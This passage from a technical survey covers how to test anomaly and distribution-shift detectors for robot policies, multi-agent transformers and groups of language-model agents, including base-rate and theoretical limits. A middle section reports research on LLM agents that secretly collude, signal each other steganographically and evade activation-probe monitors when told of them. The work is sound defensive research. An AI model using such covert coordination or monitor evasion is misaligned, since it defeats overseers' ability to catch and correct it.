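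A *no-fault baseline* measures the drift directly. The tester takes normal episodes, labels everything after step 166 as abnormal, and calculates the AUROC. Lyapunov divergence reached 0.812, and five other detectors reached between 0.64 and 0.68. The autoencoder and the kernel density estimate were below 0.5, which means their scores tended to fall during an episode, so a raw comparison would underrate them.

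Correcting a raw AUROC by subtracting the baseline and adding 0.5 can penalise good detectors. A detector that separates faulty from normal steps perfectly has a raw AUROC of 1 with or without drift, but with a baseline of 0.65, the correction would lower its score to 0.85. Mittag and colleagues report this correction but rank detectors by matched-time comparison.

For live faults, the matched run controls for time but not position. By step 300, a lander with a stuck engine may be far from the lander in the matched fault-free run. The comparison therefore includes the consequences of the fault, which is reasonable because a deployed detector would encounter them too.

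Drift can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a new method. In a pilot for their later study, Mittag and colleagues tested one policy with the raw comparison, and adding the action as an input seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. When they matched times and used ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.01.

Tests that score whole runs can have a similar flaw. Successful robot runs usually stop when the task is done, while failed runs continue to the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps therefore catches mostly failures, even though it uses no sensor data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared such an alarm with the failure predictor of Römer and colleagues, using *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of successful runs with no alarm. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the fixed-step alarm scored 0.971 and the predictor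 0.712. Every failed run lasted the full 38 steps, and 94% of successful runs ended before the alarm went off.

The researchers also considered only the runs still under way at a quarter of the maximum length. The clock classifies all of these runs the same way, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5, compared with 0.533 for the predictor. In a separate experiment with 816 new episodes, changing only the rule for when runs stop raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965, which confirms that the clock's high accuracy came from the stopping rule.

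The predictor still has some use. On *time-weighted accuracy*, which gives less credit for later alarms, the clock never significantly beat it and was clearly worse on two of the five tasks.

Tests that predate robot monitors have the same flaw. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that many anomalies in a widely used collection were near the end of the data, so an algorithm that always flagged the last point had an excellent chance of being right.

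### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM had the best mean AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* but took the longest to raise an alarm, averaging 271.9 steps out of a possible 334. For action-conditioned dynamics, its average was 334.0, which means it never detected the fault in time. Its alarms came late or not at all because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data. Faulty steps often scored higher than the same steps in the normal run but stayed below that threshold.

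On dynamics scaling, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to detect the change, while time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. An operator might well prefer the faster detector despite its lower AUROC. However, most detectors other than PEDM used a high percentile of normal scores as their threshold, so part of their speed comes from a more permissive rule.

In the later study, Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold for nearly all detectors at the 95th percentile of scores on normal steps. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps, though on a different set of faults and environments. This threshold also raises an alarm on about 5% of normal steps, or 25 times in a normal 500-step episode. Random alarms at that rate would come about 20 steps after a fault on average, so PEDM's short delay is probably partly due to chance.

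A short delay can be a side effect of false alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, CUSUM was the fastest detector of action-conditioned dynamics, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470. This means its scores tended to be slightly lower with the fault than without it, so its alarms are very unlikely to have been a response to the fault. Leaving misses out of the average can also make the delay look short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can have a low detection time because it flags every run immediately or because it flags very few runs. A delay is therefore informative only alongside recall and the false positive rate.

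### One environment and one policy

All the results in the two *OOD-RL-Bench* tables come from one policy in one simulated environment with only eight state variables. The 20 episodes per fault show how much results vary between landings, but not how they would change with another policy, which might visit different states and so give the detectors different normal data. Mittag and colleagues present the rankings as a demonstration of the benchmark, not as a general assessment of the detectors.

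Their later study covers ten policies in each of six environments. On the four faults common to all six, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.913 in LunarLander but 0.698 in Acrobot, where the policy must swing up a two-part pendulum.

The broader study's headline results use only those four faults, because no others passed the checks on fault size in every environment. Observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, the hardest faults in the original benchmark, each failed the checks in four environments. In the two where observation delay passed, the best detectors reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72. Action-conditioned dynamics remained hard to detect on Acrobot, where the best AUROC was 0.645, but not in a simplified version of the video game Breakout, where it was 0.897. The broader study's high average scores are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch these two types of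 fault.

### When failures are rare

Faults are usually common in tests but may be rare in deployment. Suppose a safety monitor has 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate, roughly what Feng and colleagues achieved with their combined detectors for language models. If it checks a million conversations, of which 100 are bad, it will catch about 45 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

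| | Bad conversations | Normal conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 45 | 9,999 | 10,044 |

The monitor catches 45 bad conversations and misses 55. Only one alarm in 223 is correct. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding those 45 conversations takes about 335 hours.

The share of correct alarms, called *precision*, is

precision = R · p / (R · p + F · (1 − p)),

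where R is recall, F is the false positive rate and p is the share of cases that are bad. In a test set with equal numbers of good and bad conversations, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't reveal the difference because it doesn't depend on p.

Better recall would barely help, because even with a recall of 100%, only one alarm in 101 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the present recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 22,000, and raising the threshold enough to achieve this would also reduce recall. If 1% of the normal conversations were in Swahili, which the monitors using Mahalanobis distance nearly always flagged, the number of alarms would roughly double.

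Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers in that field still do not clearly understand what counts as a low false alarm rate.

The answer depends on what an alarm costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated it for simulated robot arms that stop, reset and start again after every alarm. They assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. One of their policies failed in 13.7% of runs, and each failure wasted 220 steps, worth about 0.23 resets. A perfect detector could save that much per failure. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot needed both a reset and another attempt. The savings and losses balance at a false alarm rate of

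(0.137 × 0.23) / (0.863 × 1.24) ≈ 2.9%.

The limit on the false-alarm rate was 2.0% to 3.3% across the two main policies and different assumptions about when false alarms occur, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. A real monitor that counted steps since the arm last made progress caught 88% of the first policy's failures, but on average not until step 133, which lowered its limit to 1.0%. Its threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but the rate on new data was 7.25%, so using the monitor was worse than never intervening.

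These limits depend on the assumed costs, and every failure in the study was a harmless timeout. An operator whose robot could injure someone would accept far more false alarms. The extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a reset. Even then, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening on the two main policies. On a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor reduced the total cost, even with a full reset after each alarm.

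## Testing detectors on groups of transformer agents

A *transformer* is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence. Its *attention* layers update each item's representation with a weighted mixture of the others. To run a group of agents, engineers usually either have one transformer control every agent or have several language models each control one agent and exchange messages. A detector can use different signals in each design.

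### One network for the whole team

Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, introduced the *Multi-Agent Transformer* (MAT), which controls a whole team. Suppose the team is five warehouse robots. An *encoder* takes in all five observations and produces one vector per robot, ô₁ to ô₅. Attention mixes the observations, so each vector also depends on what the other robots observe. A *decoder* then produces the actions in order. The first robot's action depends only on the encoded observations, the second robot's also depends on the first robot's action, and so on. The probability of the team's joint action is therefore

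π(a₁, …, a₅ | o₁, …, o₅) = Πₘ π(aₘ | ô₁, …, ô₅, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

If each robot has five possible actions, the decoder computes 25 probabilities per step instead of one for each of the 3,125 joint actions.

Wen and colleagues measured how well the team performed but did not test a detector, so the MAT column below is an inference from detectors on other networks.

| Where a detector can read | Multi-Agent Transformer | Group of language models |
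|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All the agents' observations | Each agent's instructions, tool results and incoming messages |
| Activations | One encoded vector per agent | One vector per token, separately in each model |
| Attention | Weights between agents | Weights between tokens in one model's context |
| Probabilities | Each agent's possible actions, given the actions of earlier agents | Each model's possible next tokens |
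| Outputs | The joint action | Messages, votes and tool calls |

An engineer could fit a distance score to the encoder's vectors from normal runs. But Wen and colleagues trained the encoder to predict future reward, so its vectors may omit differences that don't affect reward, much as the image classifier gave dogs and cats similar features.

Action probabilities can mislead a detector because MAT draws its actions from them. It will usually give its own choices a high probability, even if the observations are nonsense. The probability is more informative when something else determined the action, such as a jammed motor or another company's robot. Suppose two robots turned the same way 98% of the time in training, left and right equally often, and now turn independently. Each robot's own record still looks normal, but the decoder gives a mismatch a probability of only 2%, so the score −log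 p jumps from 0.02 to 3.9 when they turn different ways. The score would miss the opposite change, from independent turns to matching ones, because every combination would have been equally likely in training.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the order of the agents matters because early agents influence later ones. One strange action by the first robot can make the probabilities for the other four unusual too, so five high scores at the same step may have a single cause.

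In a group of language models, no single network receives all the information, so a monitor has to combine signals from each model. It can read activations only if the operator runs the models or the provider cooperates. Otherwise it has to rely on messages, tool calls and any probabilities the provider makes available.

### Unfamiliar teammates

For a test, a competent teammate with unfamiliar habits is harder to create than a saboteur. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) used the same algorithm with different random seeds to train teams, which can lead them to learn different conventions. For example, one team might learn to pass on the left and another on the right, so each does well alone but they clash when mixed. Wang and colleagues checked that their teams' conventions were incompatible. Without this check, a test could label a teammate "unfamiliar" even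 though it behaves just like the old ones.

In one study, agents trained alongside five teams, each produced by a different learning algorithm. The researchers then tested the agents with new teams produced by the same algorithms using different random seeds. In another version, the test teams came from algorithms that weren't used in training. The study compared two methods for training the agents, and agents trained with either method earned less reward with the new teammates on a pursuit task and four StarCraft battles.

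The better method, POAM, includes a network that predicts teammates' observations and actions. Its predictions improved during each episode as it gathered information about the team. Wang and colleagues did not use the prediction errors to raise alarms. A detector based on these errors would tend to give high scores early in an episode even with familiar teammates, so its threshold should depend on the time step.

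Testing MAT this way takes an extra step because MAT normally controls every robot. The tester would have to replace one robot's action with another policy's choice. The decoder also uses that action to choose the later robots' actions, but the outside robot may not have acted yet. In that case, MAT would have to use its own prediction of the action, and the share of wrong predictions could serve as an OOD score.

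### Changing team sizes

*FLICKERFUSION* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) added agents in the middle of an episode. In a game of tag, the agents trained with one to four prey and one to four predators. Test episodes began with one of each, and one to three more joined later. Performance fell when the newcomers arrived, and fell further when their number exceeded anything in training, such as five predators after a maximum of four. Removing agents is often a milder test, because units in games like StarCraft die during normal play.

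Attention can handle any number of agents, but its weights sum to 1, so adding agents reduces the weight on each existing one. Suppose a nearby predator has an attention score of 2 and every other agent has a score of 0. The predator gets 71% of the weight when there are three other agents and 51% when there are seven. A detector could flag this drop, although counting the agents would be simpler.

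Koh and colleagues' remedy is for each agent to ignore any surplus agents, chosen at random at every step. If six predators are present and training had at most four, each agent ignores two, so the policy network always receives a familiar number. A detector that reads the network's inputs after this selection would also find only four predators, while one that reads the original observations would find six.

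These experiments measured reward, not detection, but a tester could add a detector and compare each run with a matched run without the newcomer.

The tester should also record whether each change harms the team. Wen and colleagues trained MAT on eight StarCraft scenarios and tested it on six others without further training. It won every battle in the scenario with eight marines on each side, but at most 3.1% of battles in each of the other five. MAT teams trained directly on four of those five won between 90.6% and 100% of their battles, so those four were winnable. A detector that raised an alarm for every new line-up would have given a useful warning in five scenarios and an unnecessary one in the sixth.

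### NARCBench

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested detectors on language models that secretly work together. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts:

- *Core* has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, such as choosing which patient gets a liver transplant. Two of the four agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel in which to plan. The researchers also ran each scenario with four honest agents.
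- *Transfer* has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. It contains 36 runs with collusion instructions and 36 honest ones.
- *Stego* is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 games, and there are 20 honest games for comparison.

The researchers trained a probe on each model's activations to separate colluders from honest agents in Core. They kept only the 36 runs in which the colluders coordinated and both voted for their target. The probe finds a direction d, and agent j with activation vector zⱼ gets the score sⱼ = zⱼ · d.

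They combined the four agents' signals in five ways. *Peak suspicion* is the highest score. *Deception split* is the mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the other two. With scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and 0.0, the peak is 3.0 and the split is 2.7. If a tense topic raised every score by 2, the peak would rise to 5.0 but the split would stay at 2.7. The *asymmetry probe* is a second classifier that uses the split and the scores' mean, range and variance. *Sorted concatenation* joins the agents' full activation vectors in order of score and classifies the result. *Activation alignment* is the average similarity between the agents' activation vectors and doesn't use the scores.

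The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-32B, one of four models tested. The fourth column repeats Transfer with eight agents, again including two colluders. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the agents were not instructed to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from exchanging enough information. At least one agent colluded, by the researchers' criteria, in 229 of 480 rounds.

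| Method | Transfer | Stego | Transfer, eight agents | No instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Deception split | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry probe | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sorted concatenation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Activation alignment | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The Stego results are impressive because the conversations look innocent. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even with examples to learn from. But the best method varied. With the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, activation alignment reached 0.99 on Stego, while deception split reached only 0.40. An operator would have to choose a method before seeing such results.

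The probe scores generalized poorly to larger groups and to collusion without instructions. Part of the drop with eight agents may occur because the highest of six honest scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. Rose and colleagues caution that some of the uninstructed agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding deliberately.

Strict thresholds reduce the benefit further. On Transfer, with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false positive rate. This result is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs.

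### What a collusion probe detects

A supervised probe learns from labelled examples how colluders differ from honest agents, while an OOD detector learns only from normal data. If an agent's activations change greatly but at right angles to the probe's direction d, the probe's score stays the same. A distance score would rise, but it would also rise for harmless novelty.

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested whether detectors detected the instruction or the agent's decision to follow it. The paper reused the 50 committee scenarios with three to eight agents and added *refusers*, which received the same instruction plus a note that they had decided not to collude. A probe trained by the NARCBench method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

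AcMAS, a published anomaly detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents, had the same problem. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it because its code was not available. Their version had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating colluders from agents with no instruction, but only 0.57 for separating colluders from refusers. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated for honest reasons. This is reasonable for novelty detection, because a secret instruction is unusual whether or not the agent obeys it, but using the method to detect collusion would produce many false positives.

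Much simpler signals can also produce high scores. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size achieved an AUROC of 0.88 in separating colluders from agents with no instruction. NARCBench also scores conversations after they end, when the votes are known. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, flagging any committee with a vote for the colluders' option detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.99, but this rule cannot detect anything before the vote.

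A new probe, whose training also included refusers and other harmless look-alikes, caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false positive rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had never been used on such inputs, which may explain some of the drop.

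The activations do contain some information about the decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

A probe that mostly detects instructions can still be useful if an attacker has secretly added an instruction to an agent's context. It may also detect goals that no prompt contains. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies and gave them only honest instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 at separating these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest replies. But at the old threshold, it also flagged 21% of the honest fine-tuned groups. The experiment can't rule out that the probe responded to a trace of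 the colluders' writing style.

### Splitting the data

A convincing test must not split related data between the training and test sets. In the liver transplant scenario, for example, the colluders always argue for patient B. If a tester runs the scenario several times and splits the runs at random, a probe can learn that arguing for patient B means collusion. It will do well on the test runs without having learned anything useful about other committees. Rose and colleagues avoided this in Core by holding out one whole field at a time. Mohsin and Rahman held out groups of scenarios as well as particular wordings of the instructions.

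| What to hold out | Example | What the detector could otherwise rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Partner population | Fit with teams from some learning algorithms, test with teams from others | Habits of particular partners |
| Team size | Fit on groups of four, test on groups of eight | Score levels that depend on the number of agents |
| Scenario family | Fit on committees, test on code review | Topics, vocabulary and the colluders' usual target |
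| Model | Choose all settings on one model, test on another | Settings that happen to suit one model |

An OOD detector's test set also needs unfamiliar but harmless cases from each row. Without them, the test can't show whether the detector would raise an alarm over every new partner or larger team.

An average over scenario families can hide large differences between them. With Llama-3.1-70B, peak suspicion had an AUROC of 1.00 on code review and 0.71 on agents that planted false documents in a shared knowledge base.

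The model split is harder to interpret because Rose and colleagues chose their settings on Qwen3-32B and reused them for the other three models, but trained a new probe for each. Their results therefore show how well the method carries over to other models, but don't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. An operator who replaces a model would still need new training data, as with Dubey's monitor of step records.

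Holding out part of every factor at once quickly shrinks the training set. If a tester holds out a fifth of the scenarios and a fifth of the wordings, 64% of a balanced dataset remains for training. Also holding out a fifth each of the partners, team sizes and models leaves 33%.

Agents from the same episode must also go into the same set, either training or test, because they read the same messages and discuss the same case and are therefore not independent samples. If a tester assigns each agent in a four-agent committee separately, with an 80% chance of going into the training set, about 59% of committees will have members in both sets.

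The same dependence makes results look more precise than they are. The 480 rounds in Rose and colleagues' experiment without collusion instructions came from 48 ten-round conversations. If rounds from the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5, their overall average would be about as precise as the average of 87 independent rounds. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole episodes, or whole scenarios if each scenario has several episodes.

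A detector's threshold needs its own test on new data. Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committees to code review without changing it, and its AUROC was 0.994. But the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%, and 4.0% when they moved a probe from code review to committees. Recalibrating the threshold on honest runs of the new task would correct this.

Models that recognise a test may behave differently in deployment. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, telling agents about the monitor cut recall from 87% to 71%. Recall fell to 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade the monitor.

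## Why latent shifts are hard to detect

A latent shift leaves the data that reach the detector the same or nearly the same, which limits how well any detector can do. Many of the detection failures so far came instead from weak scores, badly placed thresholds or too little normal data, and better engineering could fix some of them.

### A limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of the detector's input in normal operation and Q the distribution after a shift. One input x may be a single reading, a transition or a whole episode. However complicated the detector is, it raises an alarm for some set A of possible inputs and stays silent for the rest. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its recall is Q(A), so

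recall − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), summed over the x in A.

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the inputs that the shift makes more likely, those with Q(x) > P(x). The largest possible value is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, summed over all x.

The factor ½ is there because the increases and decreases in probability have the same total. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. For every detector, then,

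recall ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q).

A detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the normal and shifted distributions of its inputs. This is a standard result in hypothesis testing, and *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to bound the success of privacy attacks on generative models. If the TV is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can reach at most 11% recall. Its AUROC can be at most 0.595, according to the formula ½ + TV − TV²/2 from *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). These limits hold even if the designer knows the shift in advance.

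Processing the data can't increase the distance between the normal and shifted distributions. If a detector uses a score f(x) instead of the input x, any set of scores that triggers an alarm corresponds to a set of inputs, so the best alarm rule based on scores can't outperform the best rule based on inputs.

A shift can therefore be latent for one detector but detectable by another. When two robots that used to turn independently begin to turn the same way, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0 for a monitor that observes only one robot. For a monitor that observes both, it is 0.5 after one step and more than 0.99 after seven.

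### A hidden bit

Suppose the warehouse robot often comes to a fork where one of the two aisles is blocked. A lamp shows 0 for "go left" or 1 for "go right", each half the time and independently of earlier readings. The correct choice is a bit hidden from the robot. In training, the lamp matched this hidden bit 95% of the time, so the robot learned to follow the lamp and chose correctly equally often.

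After deployment, the sensor that controls the lamp fails, and the lamp switches at random. It still shows 0 and 1 equally often, but now matches the hidden bit only 50% of the time. The robot's success rate falls from 95% to 50%.

A monitor that records the lamp and the robot's turns gets data with the same distribution as before the shift. Also recording the policy's activations or confidence doesn't help, because they depend only on the lamp. The total variation distance between the distributions before and after the shift is 0 however long the monitor records, so any detector limited to these data has an AUROC of 0.5.

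The shift becomes detectable if the monitor also records whether each turn was correct. A wrong turn is ten times as likely with the broken lamp (50% against 5%), so it adds ln 10 = 2.30 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms) to the evidence for a shift. A correct turn subtracts 0.64. With the broken lamp, wrong and correct turns are equally common, so each turn adds 0.83 nats on average. If a broken and a working lamp were equally likely beforehand, reaching odds of 100 to 1 that the lamp is broken takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats. About six turns typically suffice, or two if both are wrong.

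### Delay when a shift is nearly latent

The average evidence per step is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the shifted data from the normal data:

D = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

It is 0 only if the distributions are identical. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes it as the quantity that governs the trade-off between delay and false alarms. If α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the shift is present from the start, the average delay is approximately

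ln(1/α) / D.

Suppose the lamp deteriorates only slightly, so that it matches the hidden bit 91.6% of the time instead of 95%. Each outcome then supplies about 0.01 nats of evidence. With α = 1%, detection takes about 4.6/0.01 = 460 outcomes, by which time the robot has made about 38 wrong turns instead of the normal 23. Looking at outcomes one at a time would be almost useless, because recall could exceed the false positive rate by at most seven percentage points. This limit follows from *Pinsker's inequality*, which bounds the total variation distance by √(D/2), or 0.07 here.

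A late shift is harder to detect when the 1% limit on false alarms covers the whole run, because the detector has to stay silent through all the normal steps before the shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that the delay then has to grow at least in proportion to ln(t/α)/D for some shift times t, even if the detector knows both distributions. For a shift after 10,000 steps, this expression is about 1,380 steps. Classical change detectors avoid this growth by setting a minimum average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) instead, which allows occasional false alarms throughout the deployment. For very long run lengths, their best possible delay is approximately ln(run length)/D.

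Real detectors can be much slower than these formulas suggest. Itkin estimated a divergence of 3.5 nats per token at the onset of hallucinations. When false alarms are 100 tokens apart, that implies a delay of at least 1.3 tokens, but the best detector took 11.5. The estimate treated the 33 measured signals as independent Gaussian variables, so it may have counted the same evidence several times.

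Detection also depends on which channels a monitor watches. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) studies monitors that can watch only some channels at a time. The shortest possible detection delay depends on which group of jointly watched channels the change alters most. If a fault changes only the relation between two sensors, a monitor that never watches both together gets no evidence of it.

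An adversary who knows what a monitor records may aim for shifts with a small divergence. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) considers this possibility.

### Learning from normal data alone

The total variation limit applies even to designers who know the shifted distribution. Most designers have only normal data, and *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies what an algorithm can learn from such data.

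In Fang and colleagues' setting, the algorithm receives independent samples of normal inputs and chooses a detector from a fixed family, such as all the detectors that one neural network could implement. The detector then receives a mixture of normal and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. The set of possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions is known in advance, but the actual pair is not. Fang and colleagues call detection *learnable* if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate that the family allows as the number of samples grows. The algorithm must do this for every possible pair, with a sample size that works for all of them.

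Under mild conditions, out-of-distribution detection can't be learned from normal data alone if normal and out-of-distribution inputs overlap. Suppose both normal operation and a fault can produce a certain image. The best detector lets the image pass if faults are rare and raises an alarm if they are common. Normal training data contain no information about how common faults will be, so no algorithm can approach the best error rate in both cases. Detection is therefore not learnable when every pair of distributions is possible, unless the family of detectors is trivial.

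Detection can still be unlearnable when the normal and OOD distributions don't overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be either OOD or a normal input missing from the sample. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs if the family of detectors has limited complexity (a finite *VC dimension*), includes a detector that flags any given input, and has no upper limit on how many inputs its detectors can accept as normal.

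They also prove that, for standard neural-network detectors of sufficient size, non-overlapping pairs are learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Images from any digital camera technically meet this condition, but even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the theorem is little evidence that realistic sample sizes would be enough. They further prove that when the input space is bounded and the number of possible normal distributions is finite, detection is learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible both on the normal data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

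Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the algorithm draw samples until it has enough, instead of fixing one sample size for all cases. Under this definition, non-overlap alone still didn't guarantee learnability, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if OOD inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from the normal ones, because the algorithm can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It is also learnable when the two distributions don't overlap and are sufficiently smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

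These positive results don't apply to the broken lamp because they require normal and OOD inputs to be separate, and the lamp's readings are the same before and after the fault.

A detector can still be useful when detection isn't learnable in the sense of Fang and colleagues. Suppose normal readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and faulty ones a Gaussian with mean 5, both with variance 1. Detection isn't learnable here because the two distributions overlap at every value, but a threshold of 2.5 gives 99.4% recall with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

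An extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. The proportion of faults doesn't affect AUROC, but no single ranking works for every fault. High readings should get high OOD scores if faults raise the readings, but low scores if faults lower them. Both papers conclude that no one should expect a universal detector.

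### Four causes of latent shifts

A shift can be latent for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would reveal the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden variable changes | The lamp no longer matches the clear aisle | Measuring the hidden variable or the outcome |
| A relation across time or between agents changes | Two robots start turning the same way | Scoring several steps or agents together |
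| A part of the environment changes that the policy never visits | An emergency brake fails, but the robot never uses it | Going there, or having something else inspect it |
| The network discards the relevant features | A guard model doesn't represent whether a tool call failed | Reading the raw input or another network's features |

A hidden variable can also make two causes look alike. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) describes an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent may attribute the aircraft's behaviour to a strong crosswind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. Similarly, when a robot arm can't lift a cube, the cube may be too heavy or the arm's motor may be broken. More observations help if they include something that separates the explanations, such as the engine's temperature or the cube's weight,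 but more measurements of the aircraft's position might not help.

The data needed to detect a changed relation across time or between agents may already be recorded. A detector that scored one step at a time missed the correlated noise that Nasvytis and colleagues designed, but one that scored ten steps together detected it. A similar relation can exist between objects on one screen. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that agents learn to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. If the opponent starts to move differently, these agents miss the ball. A detector that compared the two positions could detect the change at once, but one that checked each position separately might not.

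Changes in parts of the environment that the agent never visits are the hardest to detect by passive observation. If the robot's policy never uses the emergency brake, no transition in its record involves the brake, so even a million more normal journeys would give no evidence of a fault in it. Sontakke and colleagues make the same point about agents that don't explore the part of the environment that changed. The fault does no harm until the robot needs the brake, but by then an alarm may be too late. Deliberate experiments, such as a test stop, can reveal the fault earlier.

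When a network has discarded the features that would reveal a shift, observing the remaining features for longer doesn't help. The guard models of Feng and colleagues missed failed tool calls even though the raw conversation contained the error message. A detector that reads the raw input avoids this loss, but irrelevant variation in that input can make a small change hard to detect.

### Can critic variance detect every change?

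*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim that conflicts with these limits. The method uses an ensemble of *critics*, networks that estimate the future reward from an action in a given state. Training pushes the critics toward similar estimates on data from the normal simulator and different estimates on data from simulators with altered physics. Before deployment, the developers run the critics on recorded data from the new environment. If the variance of the estimates is too high, they do not deploy the robot and instead train it on a wider range of simulated conditions.

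The paper states that any change in the dynamics outside the training range alters the true value function at least in proportion to the size of that change, and that the ensemble's variance "will reliably detect" this.

To check the claim, let φ stand for a physical parameter, such as friction, in the training environment, and φ′ for its value in the new one. Let G be the largest difference between the true values of the same state and action in the two environments. The *Bellman operator* of an environment takes an estimate of future value and updates it by one step, using that environment's dynamics. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two environments' updates of the same estimate, namely the true values in the new environment. The proof uses two inequalities:

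Δ ≤ C · |φ′ − φ| and (1 + γ) · G ≥ Δ.

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and C is a constant that depends on γ and on how smoothly the rewards, dynamics and values vary. From these, the paper concludes that

(1 + γ) · G ≥ C · |φ′ − φ|.

This doesn't follow. The first inequality is an upper bound on Δ, but the conclusion needs a lower bound. If C · |φ′ − φ| is 10, Δ could be 1 or even 0, and G could then be just as small.

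A counterexample shows that the conclusion itself is false. Suppose the robot earns reward only for delivering boxes, and the new warehouse differs only in how quickly dust settles on the robot's casing. If dust is part of the state, the dynamics have changed. But the dust doesn't affect deliveries, so the true values are identical and G is 0, while the claimed lower bound is positive. A valid lower bound would require a further assumption, such as that changing the parameter always changes the expected value by some minimum amount. This may be reasonable for the weight of a walking robot, but not for every parameter.

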